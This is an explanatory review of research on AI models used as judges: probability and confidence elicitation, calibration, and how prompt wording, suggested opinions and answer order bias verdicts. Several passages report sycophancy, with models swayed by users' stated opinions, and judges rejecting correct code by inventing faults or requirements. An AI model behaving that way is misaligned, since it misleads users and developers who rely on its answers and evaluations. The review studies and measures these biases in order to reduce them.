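A judge may answer YES for two answers when it is almost sure about one and close to guessing about the other. A probability records that difference, and it lets a developer choose the pass mark later. Suppose passing a bad answer is nine times as harmful as failing a good one. The developer should then pass only answers that the judge rates as more than 90% likely to be good, because at exactly 90% the expected harm is the same either way (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If the relative harms change, the developer can move the mark without running the judge again. Anyone who later learns which answers were good can also check whether about 90% of the answers rated 90% were good.

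Finer verdicts help with best-of-N selection too. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* estimates that a noisy judge scoring on a continuous scale achieves 57.6% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice. With the same noise but only five score levels, the judge achieves 40.8%.

### Two routes to a number

It is simpler to ask the judge for a number. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) has the judge answer True or False and then give its confidence from 0 to 100, following a rubric for how to state it.

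The other route requires access to the model's token probabilities, which software usually reports as logarithms. A program finds the position of the verdict in the reply and converts the logarithms back into probabilities. It then adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean YES, does the same for NO, and ignores everything else. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula:

P(YES) = (total for YES tokens) / (total for YES tokens + total for NO tokens).

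If "YES" has probability 0.60, "Yes" 0.12, "NO" 0.06 and "No" 0.02, the result is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.

A judge's token probabilities and its stated confidence can give different numbers. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), either one can match a model's accuracy when the other doesn't.

### Same most likely score, different expected score

Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5, and software records the probability of each score.

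| Answer | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4 | 0.3 + 2.2 + 1.75 = 4.25 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 1.05 + 2.2 + 0.5 = 3.75 |

The judge's text shows only a tie. In March 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether the difference hidden in the judge's distribution over scores reflects answer quality. They used GPT-4o and three small open-weight judges on 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a collection of questions with a preferred and a worse answer, and on 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human verdicts were unanimous. The judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, scored both answers in one request, or picked one without scoring. They did each task both with and without first writing a brief explanation. The researchers ran requests that showed two answers in both orders and counted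 a tie as half right.

The mean verdict was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format, prompt and question set. When the judges scored each response separately and gave no explanation, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean was 72% accurate on those. A tie counts as 50% accuracy, so this added 3.7 points overall. Increasing the scale from 9 levels to 99 lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o's most likely score to 81.7%, so a finer scale was not a substitute for taking the mean.

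When only the most likely verdict was used, GPT-4o was also 5.7 points more accurate at picking between two answers than at scoring them separately. Using the mean of the possible verdicts reduced the gap to 2.5 points, so over half of the advantage came from the coarseness of the most likely scores.

### Reasoning first removes the doubt

Wang and colleagues found that a judge's distribution over possible verdicts is narrower when it writes an explanation first. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately on a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When it picked between answers, the standard deviation on the same scale fell from 0.065 to 0.002, which leaves almost no uncertainty to measure. Wang and colleagues think that a judge commits to one line of reasoning as it writes, so its verdict no longer reflects its initial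 uncertainty.

In the two scoring formats, the mean was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. For separate scoring on RewardBench, leaving out the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean by an average of 6.5 points, but that of the most likely score by only 1.4. But the small judges often needed an explanation to pick between two answers. Without one, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

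Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt per format and sampled one explanation per request. Sampling several explanations and averaging the verdicts might restore some of the uncertainty that is lost with a single explanation, but it would take more compute. The models they used as judges are also old by now, and newer models often reason at length before they reply.

### Calibration and the Brier score

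A judge is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the answers are good. For example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% should be good. To measure calibration, researchers usually group judgments with similar probabilities and find the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of good answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

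The Brier score doesn't need groups. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)².

Lower is better. Here are three imaginary judges of the same four answers, two good and two bad.

| Judge | Good answers | Bad answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.2 | (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.045 |
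| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.47 |

The undecided judge is perfectly calibrated, since half of the answers it rates at 50% are good, but it can't tell good answers from bad. The overconfident judge is badly calibrated and has the worst Brier score, yet it ranks both good answers above both bad ones. A developer with some labelled answers could correct the overconfident judge's numbers by fitting a rising curve that turns 0.98 into something like 0.8 and 0.97 into 0.3, but no such curve can help the undecided judge.

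*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* includes a short proof that rescaling scores with a strictly increasing function never changes which answer scores highest. Recalibrating this way can correct what a pass mark means, but it can't improve best-of-N selection.

Easy questions can also make a judge look calibrated. A judge that always states 95% confidence has no calibration error on a benchmark where it is right 95% of the time. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) found that the stated confidence of a Llama 70B judge had a calibration error of 4.5 points on RewardBench, but 14.5 points on the harder JudgeBench.

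### Finding verdicts that are probably wrong

If a judge's doubt is informative, its least certain verdicts should contain most of its mistakes, and people could check only those. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, October 2026) tested this on five benchmarks, with panels of 5 to 17 judges choosing between two options. The majority vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of items, depending on the benchmark.

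Two of their baselines show what probabilities add to votes. One measures how evenly the votes split. The other averages the judges' token probabilities into a single *p* and computes its entropy,

H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is largest at 0.5. A wrong verdict looked riskier than a right one 63% of the time by votes and 67% by probabilities, averaged over the benchmarks, where 50% is chance. Probabilities did better on all five.

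Ba and colleagues then built a more elaborate risk score. They fitted a model in which the log-odds of a judge's probability depend on the panel's shared preference, the judge's own leanings and the conditions of the request, such as a stricter rubric. The model predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' responses. An item looks risky if the predicted preference is close to even (*U*), if the judges are unsure or depart from their predictions (*C*), or if changing the conditions shifts the probabilities (*S*). The method converts each of these into a percentile between 0 and 1 and combines them:

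risk = 1 − [(1 − *U*)(1 − *C*)(1 − *S*)]^(1/3).

On one item, 80% of the judges agreed on the wrong answer. The method still flagged the item because its percentiles of 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833 gave a risk of 0.955.

This score ranked a wrong verdict as riskier than a correct one 70% of the time. In the lowest-risk half of the items, the majority verdict was wrong on 14.7%, compared with 17.4% when the half was chosen by entropy and about 27% for all items. The gains are useful but fairly small over plain entropy, and on a benchmark about hallucinations the two hardly differed (73.2% against 72.8%). Even the safest half of the Chatbot Arena items had an error rate of 19.5%.

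### Confidence in a training reward

Another study from October 2026, *Judging the Judges*, gave judges less weight during training when their ratings were less certain. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the medical and science questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with two judges rating each answer against its rubric from 1 to 5. They used the token probabilities to compute each judge's expected rating *E* and the variance *V* around it, then weighted the judge by 1 / (1 + *V*).

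Suppose one judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to a rating of 4 and 0.1 to a rating of 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, its variance is 0.09 and its weight is 0.92. The other judge assigns 0.5 to a rating of 1 and 0.5 to a rating of 5. Its expected rating is 3, its variance is 4 and its weight is 0.2. The weighted average is 3.9, while a plain average would be 3.55.

A filter excludes answers on which the judges disagree too much. On the medical questions, if their ratings differ by more than 1.2 points (30% of the width of the scale), the answer receives the average reward of the other answers to that question, so it has no effect on training. In the example, the ratings differ by 1.1 points, so the answer is kept.

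The table shows the HealthBench scores of policies trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Both, weighted by confidence, no filter | 0.330 |
| Both, whole-number ratings, filter | 0.295 |
| Both, weighted by confidence, filter | 0.364 |

The combination beat either judge alone, and it still scored highest when a model from another family graded the answers. But small changes affected the results a lot. With a different pair of judges, raising the filter's threshold from 30% to 35% reduced the share of answers it removed from 5% to 2%, and the score on a sample of HealthBench fell from 0.330 to 0.273, below the 0.314 scored with no filter. Differences between training runs may explain much of this, and the error margins for HealthBench don't cover them. On GPQA Diamond, a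 science test for which Liu and colleagues did train each policy five times, the combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The weights also increase with a judge's certainty, whether or not the judge is right, so a judge that puts all its probability on the wrong rating gets the full weight of 1.

### Token probabilities disappear and stated numbers cluster

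Many developers can't use token probabilities. Hsiao reports that Claude models have never returned them and that Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro. GPT-4o returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations.

Token probabilities, where they are available, can be close to 0 or 1 for no good reason. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compares them with the judge's stated probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. When the token probabilities for answer A averaged 0.98, A was better only 61% of the time. When the judge stated a probability of 0.8 or more, the average was 0.88 and A was better 76% of the time. Across five ranges of probability, the average error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. These averages weight each range equally, however few pairs it contains.

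Hsiao argues that stated confidence is now the better choice for newer models, reversing the old advice to prefer token probabilities. Across four GPT models, stated confidence agreed better with experts' ratings of summaries in each new generation, while expected scores from token probabilities showed no steady trend. The comparison isn't clean, because one prompt asked for a rating and the other for True or False with a confidence. Still, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also finds that one stated probability summarizes a strong model's beliefs well. For the best models, it had more than 90% of the predictive value of a belief inferred from many responses. Weak models' stated probabilities were much less informative.

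Asking models to state a number also has a drawback, because they use very few different numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions, but was right on only 79% of those. A judge that did this would produce many ties at the top, much as one that gives whole-number scores does. A scale from 0 to 20 worked modestly better for every model. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models still chose numbers near the top.

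A warning in the prompt also helps. When Hsiao told judges that they had been overconfident in the past, calibration error fell by 4.5 points for older models and 3.6 for newer ones. When the judges also had to argue for both True and False, the older models lost some accuracy but the newer ones did not. Developers with access to a model's internals can use those instead. Radharapu and colleagues trained a simple linear formula to predict from a judge's internal activity whether its verdict was right. This cut the Llama judge's calibration error on JudgeBench from 14.5 points to 7.7, but raised it on the easier RewardBench from 4.5 to 6.7.

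Judges will probably continue to differ in how well they state their uncertainty. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and newer models weren't always better.

### The probability of what?

A probability is only as clear as the event it describes. "This answer is correct" and "most people would prefer this answer" can deserve very different probabilities, and a high probability for one may hide doubt about the other. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a panel of three judges assessed the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence contradicted the claim for healthy people but raised a concern about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The judges could have answered "conflicting", which was the dataset's label,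 but the panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. It made this kind of error on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. When Xu asked individual judges in a new request whether the evidence was two-sided, two of them said yes for about two-thirds of the claims they had got wrong in this way.

Asking about several things at once can change the probabilities too. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other positions, either one position per request or all in one request. In a joint request, the model writes each prediction after seeing its earlier ones. The two formats produced different distributions of predictions from the same evidence. Joint predictions fitted together better but were less faithful to the known points and to the type of curve named in the prompt. Warning the model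 that the points didn't determine the curve made separate predictions vary more where the curve was uncertain, as they should, but had much less effect on joint ones. In joint requests, the model could also appear confident at each step and still give different predictions from one run to the next.

Lei and Cooper studied prediction for use in optimization, and their models didn't reason first, so the results may not carry over to judges. But a similar choice between separate and joint requests arises with judges. Earth can't be closest to the Sun in both early January and early July, so the probabilities of those two answers should add up to no more than 100%. A judge that sees the answers in separate requests might give them 80% and 40%. A joint request might bring the total down to 100% without making either number more accurate.

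## Does the wording of the question decide the verdict?

The question "What is the error in this answer?" plainly presupposes that the answer contains an error. The other formats also rest on assumptions, though these are usually less obvious.

| Format | Request | What it takes for granted | A rewording that avoids this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | "Which answer is better? Reply A or B." | One answer is better, even if they are "In early January" and "Early in January" | "Which answer is better, if either? Reply A, B or TIE." |
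| Separate scoring against a rubric | "Score the explanation of Earth's orbit from 1 to 5." | The answer should explain the orbit, though the user asked only for a date | "If the question calls for an explanation, score it from 1 to 5. Otherwise reply NOT APPLICABLE." |
| Yes/no verification | "Is this answer correct?" | Nothing false, but it names only one of the two possible verdicts | "Is this answer correct or incorrect?" |
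| Open critique | "What is the error in this answer?" | There is an error | "List any errors. If you find none, reply NO ERROR FOUND." |
| Probability elicitation | "What is the probability that this answer is right?" | "Right" has one meaning, though the long answer combines a wrong month with several true statements | "What is the probability that the month in this answer is correct?" |

The rewordings help but aren't perfectly neutral. "Correct or incorrect" still puts one word first, and "List any errors" still sends the judge looking for errors. A prompt can also push a judge without presupposing anything, for example by adding an opinion ("It's certainly A") or by asking the judge to fix the answer if it is wrong. Most experiments test these weaker pushes. Some test judges, while others test models that answer users' questions, so applying the latter results to judges is an inference.

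### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In March 2026, Jin and Chen tested whether a longer request makes judges stricter when they review code. Five models reviewed over 1,400 short Python programs, half correct and half with a bug, from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. The study used three prompts. The first asked only for a verdict, the second added an explanation, and the third added a fix. The table gives the models' error rates, in percent, on HumanEval's 164 pairs of programs, with the prompts in that order.

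| Judge | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 2.4 → 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 8.5 → 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 2.4 → 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 17.1 → 6.7 → 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 14.6 → 4.9 |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 120 correct programs instead of 43 and caught four more buggy ones. On MBPP, its false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. The other models changed less, or less consistently. Asking Mistral for an explanation alone made it reject fewer correct programs on all three benchmarks. For Claude and Gemini, the effect on HumanEval is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same prompt. When Jin and Chen ran the longest prompt again as the baseline for another experiment, Claude's false rejection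 rate was 46.0% instead of 36.0%, and Gemini's was 25.0% instead of 34.1%.

Jin and Chen think that asking a model to explain and fix code leads it to assume the code is wrong. This can't be the whole reason, because about two-thirds of GPT-4o's increase on HumanEval came with the second prompt, which asked why the code does or does not meet the requirement and so favoured neither verdict. The content of the explanations shouldn't have mattered either, because the prompts asked for the YES or NO first. Apparently, asking for an explanation was enough to make GPT-4o stricter.

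Of 4,190 explanations that the judges gave for wrongly rejecting a program, 48% described a supposed logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it, and another 14% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

### A repeat on newer models

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. With the original scoring, these models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct when given the longest prompt, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results. The labels were also less reliable than they looked, because the released code for checking MBPP programs defined the tests but never ran them.

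After Farrag removed the programs whose labels failed an audit, asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false rejection rate by 5.4 points. Farrag then looked for inputs that would break the remaining programs labeled correct, and found defects in 79 that had passed the audit. Many of the apparent false rejections had therefore been right. With the labels corrected, the false rejection rate was 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% with an explanation and fix, a difference of 2.2 points. But Farrag searched for defects in the programs that judges had rejected under the longest prompt, which favors that prompt, so the real increase is probably between 2.2 and 5.4 points.

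The false acceptance rate hardly changed (1.0% for a verdict alone, 0.8% with an explanation and fix). With the longer prompt, 93.1% of the fixes for correctly rejected programs passed the tests. Farrag estimates that for every 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, a developer would get about two extra false rejections and nine fixes that pass. Many developers would accept that trade-off, though few would have accepted the one with GPT-4o.

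### A stricter judge or a worse one

A judge that rejects more correct programs may have become stricter, or it may have become worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = *z*(share of correct programs accepted) − *z*(share of buggy programs accepted),

where *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. If a judge only raises its standard, both shares fall and d′ stays the same.

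In the HumanEval figures above, Gemini's d′ is 2.0 with both the shortest and the longest prompt, so only its threshold changed. Claude's d′ rises from 2.6 to 2.9, though the second figure depends on a single buggy program. Llama's falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so it became stricter and less accurate. GPT-4o accepted no buggy programs with the longer prompts, so its d′ is undefined for those prompts.

A shift in threshold is the easier problem to fix, because a developer who has the judge's probabilities can move the pass mark back.

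Telling a judge to look for one kind of fault can make it raise more false alarms and miss other faults. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had a judge look for errors in chains of reasoning. The judge caught 48 percentage points more omissions when the prompt included a taxonomy of errors than when it was generic, with no more false alarms. Adding an instruction to check for missing premises helped it catch another 11 points, but false alarms on sound reasoning rose from 20% to 50%, and the judge became worse at spotting contradictions and hallucinations. These problems appeared only when the prompt singled out one kind of fault, so more detail in the request isn't harmful in itself.

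### Why some judges reject too much and others accept too much

The code reviewers' strictness is hard to reconcile with Jain and colleagues' study, in which judges approved most of the invalid feedback they saw. *SLMJury* (2026) also found judges too lenient. Among its three best small judges, 60% to 65% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, although this share also depends on how many of the answers were wrong.

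The tasks differ in ways that could explain the contrast. The planted bugs in the code study were mostly easy to catch, so a judge was unlikely to err except by being too strict. Those judges had only a short written requirement and could imagine extra ones, while Jain and colleagues' judges could check the feedback against a corrected program and test results. The code-review prompt also told the model to act as a senior engineer who specialises in reviewing code, which may encourage fault-finding.

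A single tendency could also explain both results. A judge biased toward finding faults will reject correct code and approve feedback that reports a nonexistent fault. Testing this would require giving the same judges both tasks.

AI judges sometimes appear stricter than they are because the question they answer doesn't match the label they are scored against. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges had to flag any factual error in an answer, but the label recorded only whether the answer had adopted one particular false claim. A human review of 25 apparent false alarms found that none were actually false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had caught a different error.

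### Adding an opinion to the question

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, April 2026) tested what happens when a prompt contains an opinion about the verdict. In its judging experiment, six models chose the better of two responses to each of 500 questions. Just before the instruction to answer, the prompt suggested a verdict, such as "It's probably A", or its opposite, "It's probably not A". The suggestions varied in certainty and in grammatical form, and none gave a reason.

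Their score compares how often a model chooses A after the two opposed suggestions:

*S* = log₁₀[(P(A after a suggestion of A) + τ) / (P(A after a suggestion of not-A) + τ)],

where τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A judge that chooses A 60% of the time after "It's probably A" and 30% of the time after "It's probably not A" scores log₁₀(2) = 0.30. A judge that ignores the suggestion scores 0.

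Average scores for comparisons ranged from 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.35 for Mistral Large 3. Taken literally, these mean that suggesting A made the model about 1.8 and 22 times as likely, respectively, to choose A as suggesting the opposite did. But the averages are a poor guide to the size of the effect, because the formula exaggerates the extremes. Mistral's highest score, 5.97, came from "Consider that it's certainly A" and its opposite. A score that high is possible only if Mistral chose A about 93% of the time after the first and never after the second. If it had chosen A once in 500 trials after the second, the score would have been about 2.7, which is still a very large effect.

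The same models also gave moral verdicts on personal disputes and answered debate questions, tasks closer to ordinary answering. Mistral's average on the moral verdicts was 0.52. Bhalla and Gligorić suggest that models are easier to sway on comparisons because it is often unclear which response is better. The form of the suggestion also mattered. On comparisons, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.83 after the most confident instructions to consider A, but close to 0 after questions such as "Isn't it certainly A?"

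Few developers would write "It's certainly A" in a judge prompt, but a prompt could easily include an earlier judge's verdict or a user's comment that one answer looks better. These results suggest leaving such material out unless the judge needs it.

### What happens when models answer users

Research also finds that opinions sway models when they answer users. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared questions with statements that expressed the same claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) in response to questions, but their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for statements. "I am convinced" had the strongest effect, followed by "I believe" and then "the user believes". Two AI judges scored the responses using a rubric, and the choice of judge affected the scores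 far more than the topic did.

Newer models seem to resist questions that end in "right?" but not the user's preference behind them. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna. In most model families, older models agreed more with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the plain question "Is Luna the better choice?", while newer ones agreed less. Yet 105 of the 106 models agreed more when the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna", by an average of 24 points. Nearly all also agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?".

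Parikh also shows that the measured effect of a leading question depends on the wording of the neutral question it is compared with. Models agreed 48% of the time with "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% when the prompt also mentioned the alternative, Willow, and 71% when the question was "Should I go with Luna?" Adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1, 1.4 and 17.0 points relative to these three baselines. Experiments that report the effect of a leading question on judges have the same problem.

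A model may behave differently as a judge than when it answers questions itself. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models in both roles on questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When answering, the models could reply that the matter was debatable. When judging, they read a short argument for each side and either compared the two, with a tie allowed, or scored each from 0 to 10. On controversial questions, the share of neutral responses was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when models compared the arguments than when they answered, and 46 to 68 points lower when they scored the arguments separately, with equal scores counted as neutral. On some other topics, such as ambiguous causes, certain models were more neutral when scoring separately than when answering.

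A judge can reasonably consider a question open and still think one side's argument is better, so these verdicts aren't necessarily biased. But they show that a model's neutrality in conversation is weak evidence about its neutrality as a judge. The same caution applies to the two studies of opinions and tag questions above.

### Is there a neutral yes/no question?

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) argue in *Framing QA* that a yes/no question cannot be neutral, because it has to name one of the possible answers. Their benchmark, published in September 2026, contains questions on law, medicine and finance, with a separate set of instructions for robots. In one legal example, someone asks whom to name in a small claim against a store chain, and the right category is "courts". The yes/no question can name that category ("Is this a courts question?") or a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"),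 and it can also come with a premise that points either way.

Nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters answered without writing out any reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, where a neutral version is possible, they were right 55% to 62% of the time with neutral wording, 70% to 90% when the wording favoured the right option and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. Naming a wrong option lowered accuracy more than attaching a misleading premise to a neutral question. Mistral 7B scored 27.5% when a wrong option was named and 85.2% with the misleading premise. The gap was much smaller for Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 61.0% and 67.4%.

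Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes/no version of any case correctly. This is a strict standard, since each case had at least 54 versions, and a model that got each version right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 54 right in only 6% of cases. The models' average accuracy on yes/no questions is more informative, and it ranged from 52% to 61%, barely better than guessing.

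Naming an option in the question doesn't always make a model more likely to choose it. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey suggests. Five models classified legal texts, a task that resembles yes/no verification. In English, GPT-4o chose the second of two options 37% of the time when the question named both. When the question named only the first and asked for a yes or no, it answered no 63% of the time. The other four models shifted in the same direction.

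The five models seem to have become more sceptical of the option named in the question, whether expressing that meant answering "yes" or "no". Braun instead concludes that models favour the word "no", partly because four of the five also gave many "no" answers to "Do you disagree that…?" But all five gave fewer "no" answers to that question than they would have if they had kept to their original choices. GPT-4o, for example, gave 1,476 instead of 2,129. In German and Polish there was no clear pattern, so a developer can't assume that a prompt tested in English will behave the same way in translation.

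The direction of the bias also depends on the model. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes/no questions about simple inferences, such as whether someone who is probably coming to a party might come. They measured bias as each model's accuracy on questions where the correct answer was yes minus its accuracy where the correct answer was no. This ranged from +84 points for the smallest Qwen3 model, which nearly always answered yes, to −66 for a small Gemma 4 model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a mild bias towards yes (+10) and Claude Opus 4.7 a stronger one towards no (−25).

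Hasan and colleagues also report the lower of the two accuracies, which they call the competence floor. A model that always answers yes has a floor of 0%, and one that guesses has a floor of 50%. Of the 29 models, 9 had a floor above 50%, and the best reached 67.5%. The floor would suit judges too, since a judge can't raise it by accepting or rejecting everything. The researchers turned off or minimised reasoning where they could, so models that reason at length may do better.

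Small changes in the wording of a negative question had a large effect on accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time on questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 17.5% of the time when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid". A question like "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, so a judge prompt should ask whether an answer is "incorrect" rather than "not correct".

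### Which remedies work

Telling a model to resist the user's suggestion is unreliable. When Bhalla and Gligorić added "Do not be sycophantic" to the debate questions, some models were swayed less and others more. A five-step prompt with ten worked examples was more effective. It had the model identify what the user was suggesting, consider the answer under the opposite suggestion, reason from general knowledge, give the answer it would have given with no suggestion, and only then decide. This brought most scores close to 0 and helped most models on comparisons, though Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected. Without this prompt, the models had been limited to a single token, so some of the improvement may come from reasoning of any kind.

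UK AISI found that having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy much more than telling it not to be sycophantic. When a model is judging, a developer could similarly remove opinions from the material and ask a plain question about what is left.

Asking the question in both directions can cancel a fixed preference for one word. Suppose a judge believes an answer is 60% likely to be correct, but adds 0.2 to the probability of YES whatever the question. It will give YES a probability of 0.8 for "Is this answer correct?" and 0.6 for "Is this answer incorrect?" Averaging the first figure with 1 minus the second gives (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6, the judge's real belief. The same calculation removes a fixed preference for NO. But it can't correct a judge that imagines faults, because that judge will lean towards NO on the first question and YES on the second.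 If GPT-4o did this in the code-review study, asking twice would have doubled the number of queries without making its verdicts less strict.

Judges need an explicit option not to pick a side, but offering one is often not enough. In an early trial by Radharapu and colleagues, GPT-4o usually took a side unless the prompt offered a neutral option. The judges in their main experiment could declare a tie but seldom did, and the same was true in Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test. "No error found" may work better than "tie" because it is the natural reply when a judge has looked for errors without finding any, but none of these studies compared the two.

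Asking the judge to list the requirements before checking them is promising. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, an earlier version of their code-review study, tried two prompts that drop the request for a fix. One has the judge list what the program must do, then check each item. The other has it describe what the program should do and what it actually does, then compare the two. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval programs with the plain question, 72.0% with the list and 85.4% with the comparison. On MBPP, however, the list lowered its acceptance from 63.7% to 48.3%. The experiment included only correct programs, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%, and we don't know how many bugs the new prompts would have let through.

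When an answer is code that can be run, tests can correct some of the judge's false rejections. Jin and Chen's filter runs both the original program and the judge's proposed fix. If the original passes the tests and the fix either changes nothing or breaks the program, the filter changes the judge's verdict from NO to YES. This cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3% and slightly raised false acceptance for most models. For the newer models in Farrag's replication, the filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections. It can't help with essays or explanations, because they can't be run.

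### Which formats resist best

None of these studies tested the same slanted wording in all five formats, so any ranking of the formats is provisional. Comparisons seem the most vulnerable to slanted wording. They produced the highest scores in the SWAY experiments and the largest loss of neutrality on questions without consensus, even with ties allowed. Separate scoring stayed more neutral on those questions, but it has not been comparably tested with added opinions.

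Yes/no verification is sensitive to wording, but developers can measure the effect with two error rates and reduce it by naming both verdicts in the question. Each item in a checklist rubric is also a yes/no question, so the same weakness applies to every item, and it is worse when some items describe merits and others faults. But a rubric also helps the judge by listing what to look for across the whole answer, as the taxonomy of errors did.

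One careless question can distort an open critique more easily than any other format. Asking for the verdict and the faults in separate requests is safer, because the demand for an explanation then can't affect the verdict. Farrag's results suggest that with current models this prevents only a few false rejections per hundred correct programs. Probabilities have been tested least for wording effects, but they make it possible to average the answers to opposite questions. For a judge that has to pass or fail single answers, the best-supported choice is a plain question that names both verdicts, asked after the judge has seen or listed the requirements.

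## Does the order of presentation decide the verdict?

A developer who shows a judge a pair of answers only once can't tell whether their order decided the verdict. Researchers therefore ask twice and swap the answers the second time. The verdict is consistent if the judge picks the same answer both times, and it has flipped if the judge picks the same position, which now holds the other answer.

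### Flip rate and lean

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict flips, and position consistency is the share on which it doesn't. Neither shows which slot the judge favors, so researchers also measure a lean, such as the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot, minus one half. Here are two imaginary judges that each compare 100 pairs.

| Judge | Same answer twice | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate | Lean to first slot |
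|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% | +15 points |
| Erratic | 70 | 15 | 15 | 30% | 0 |

A judge that favors the first answer distorts results more when the order isn't random. A developer who always lists a new policy's answer first will overestimate that policy's win rate. With random order, the judge's verdicts on flipped pairs are no more accurate than chance. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that the two verdicts on a flipped pair favor opposite answers, so only one can be right.

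Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal whether a judge leans toward one position. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdict on repeated requests, yet it had the largest lean of the 21 judges, at 19 points.

### Fifteen judges, two orders

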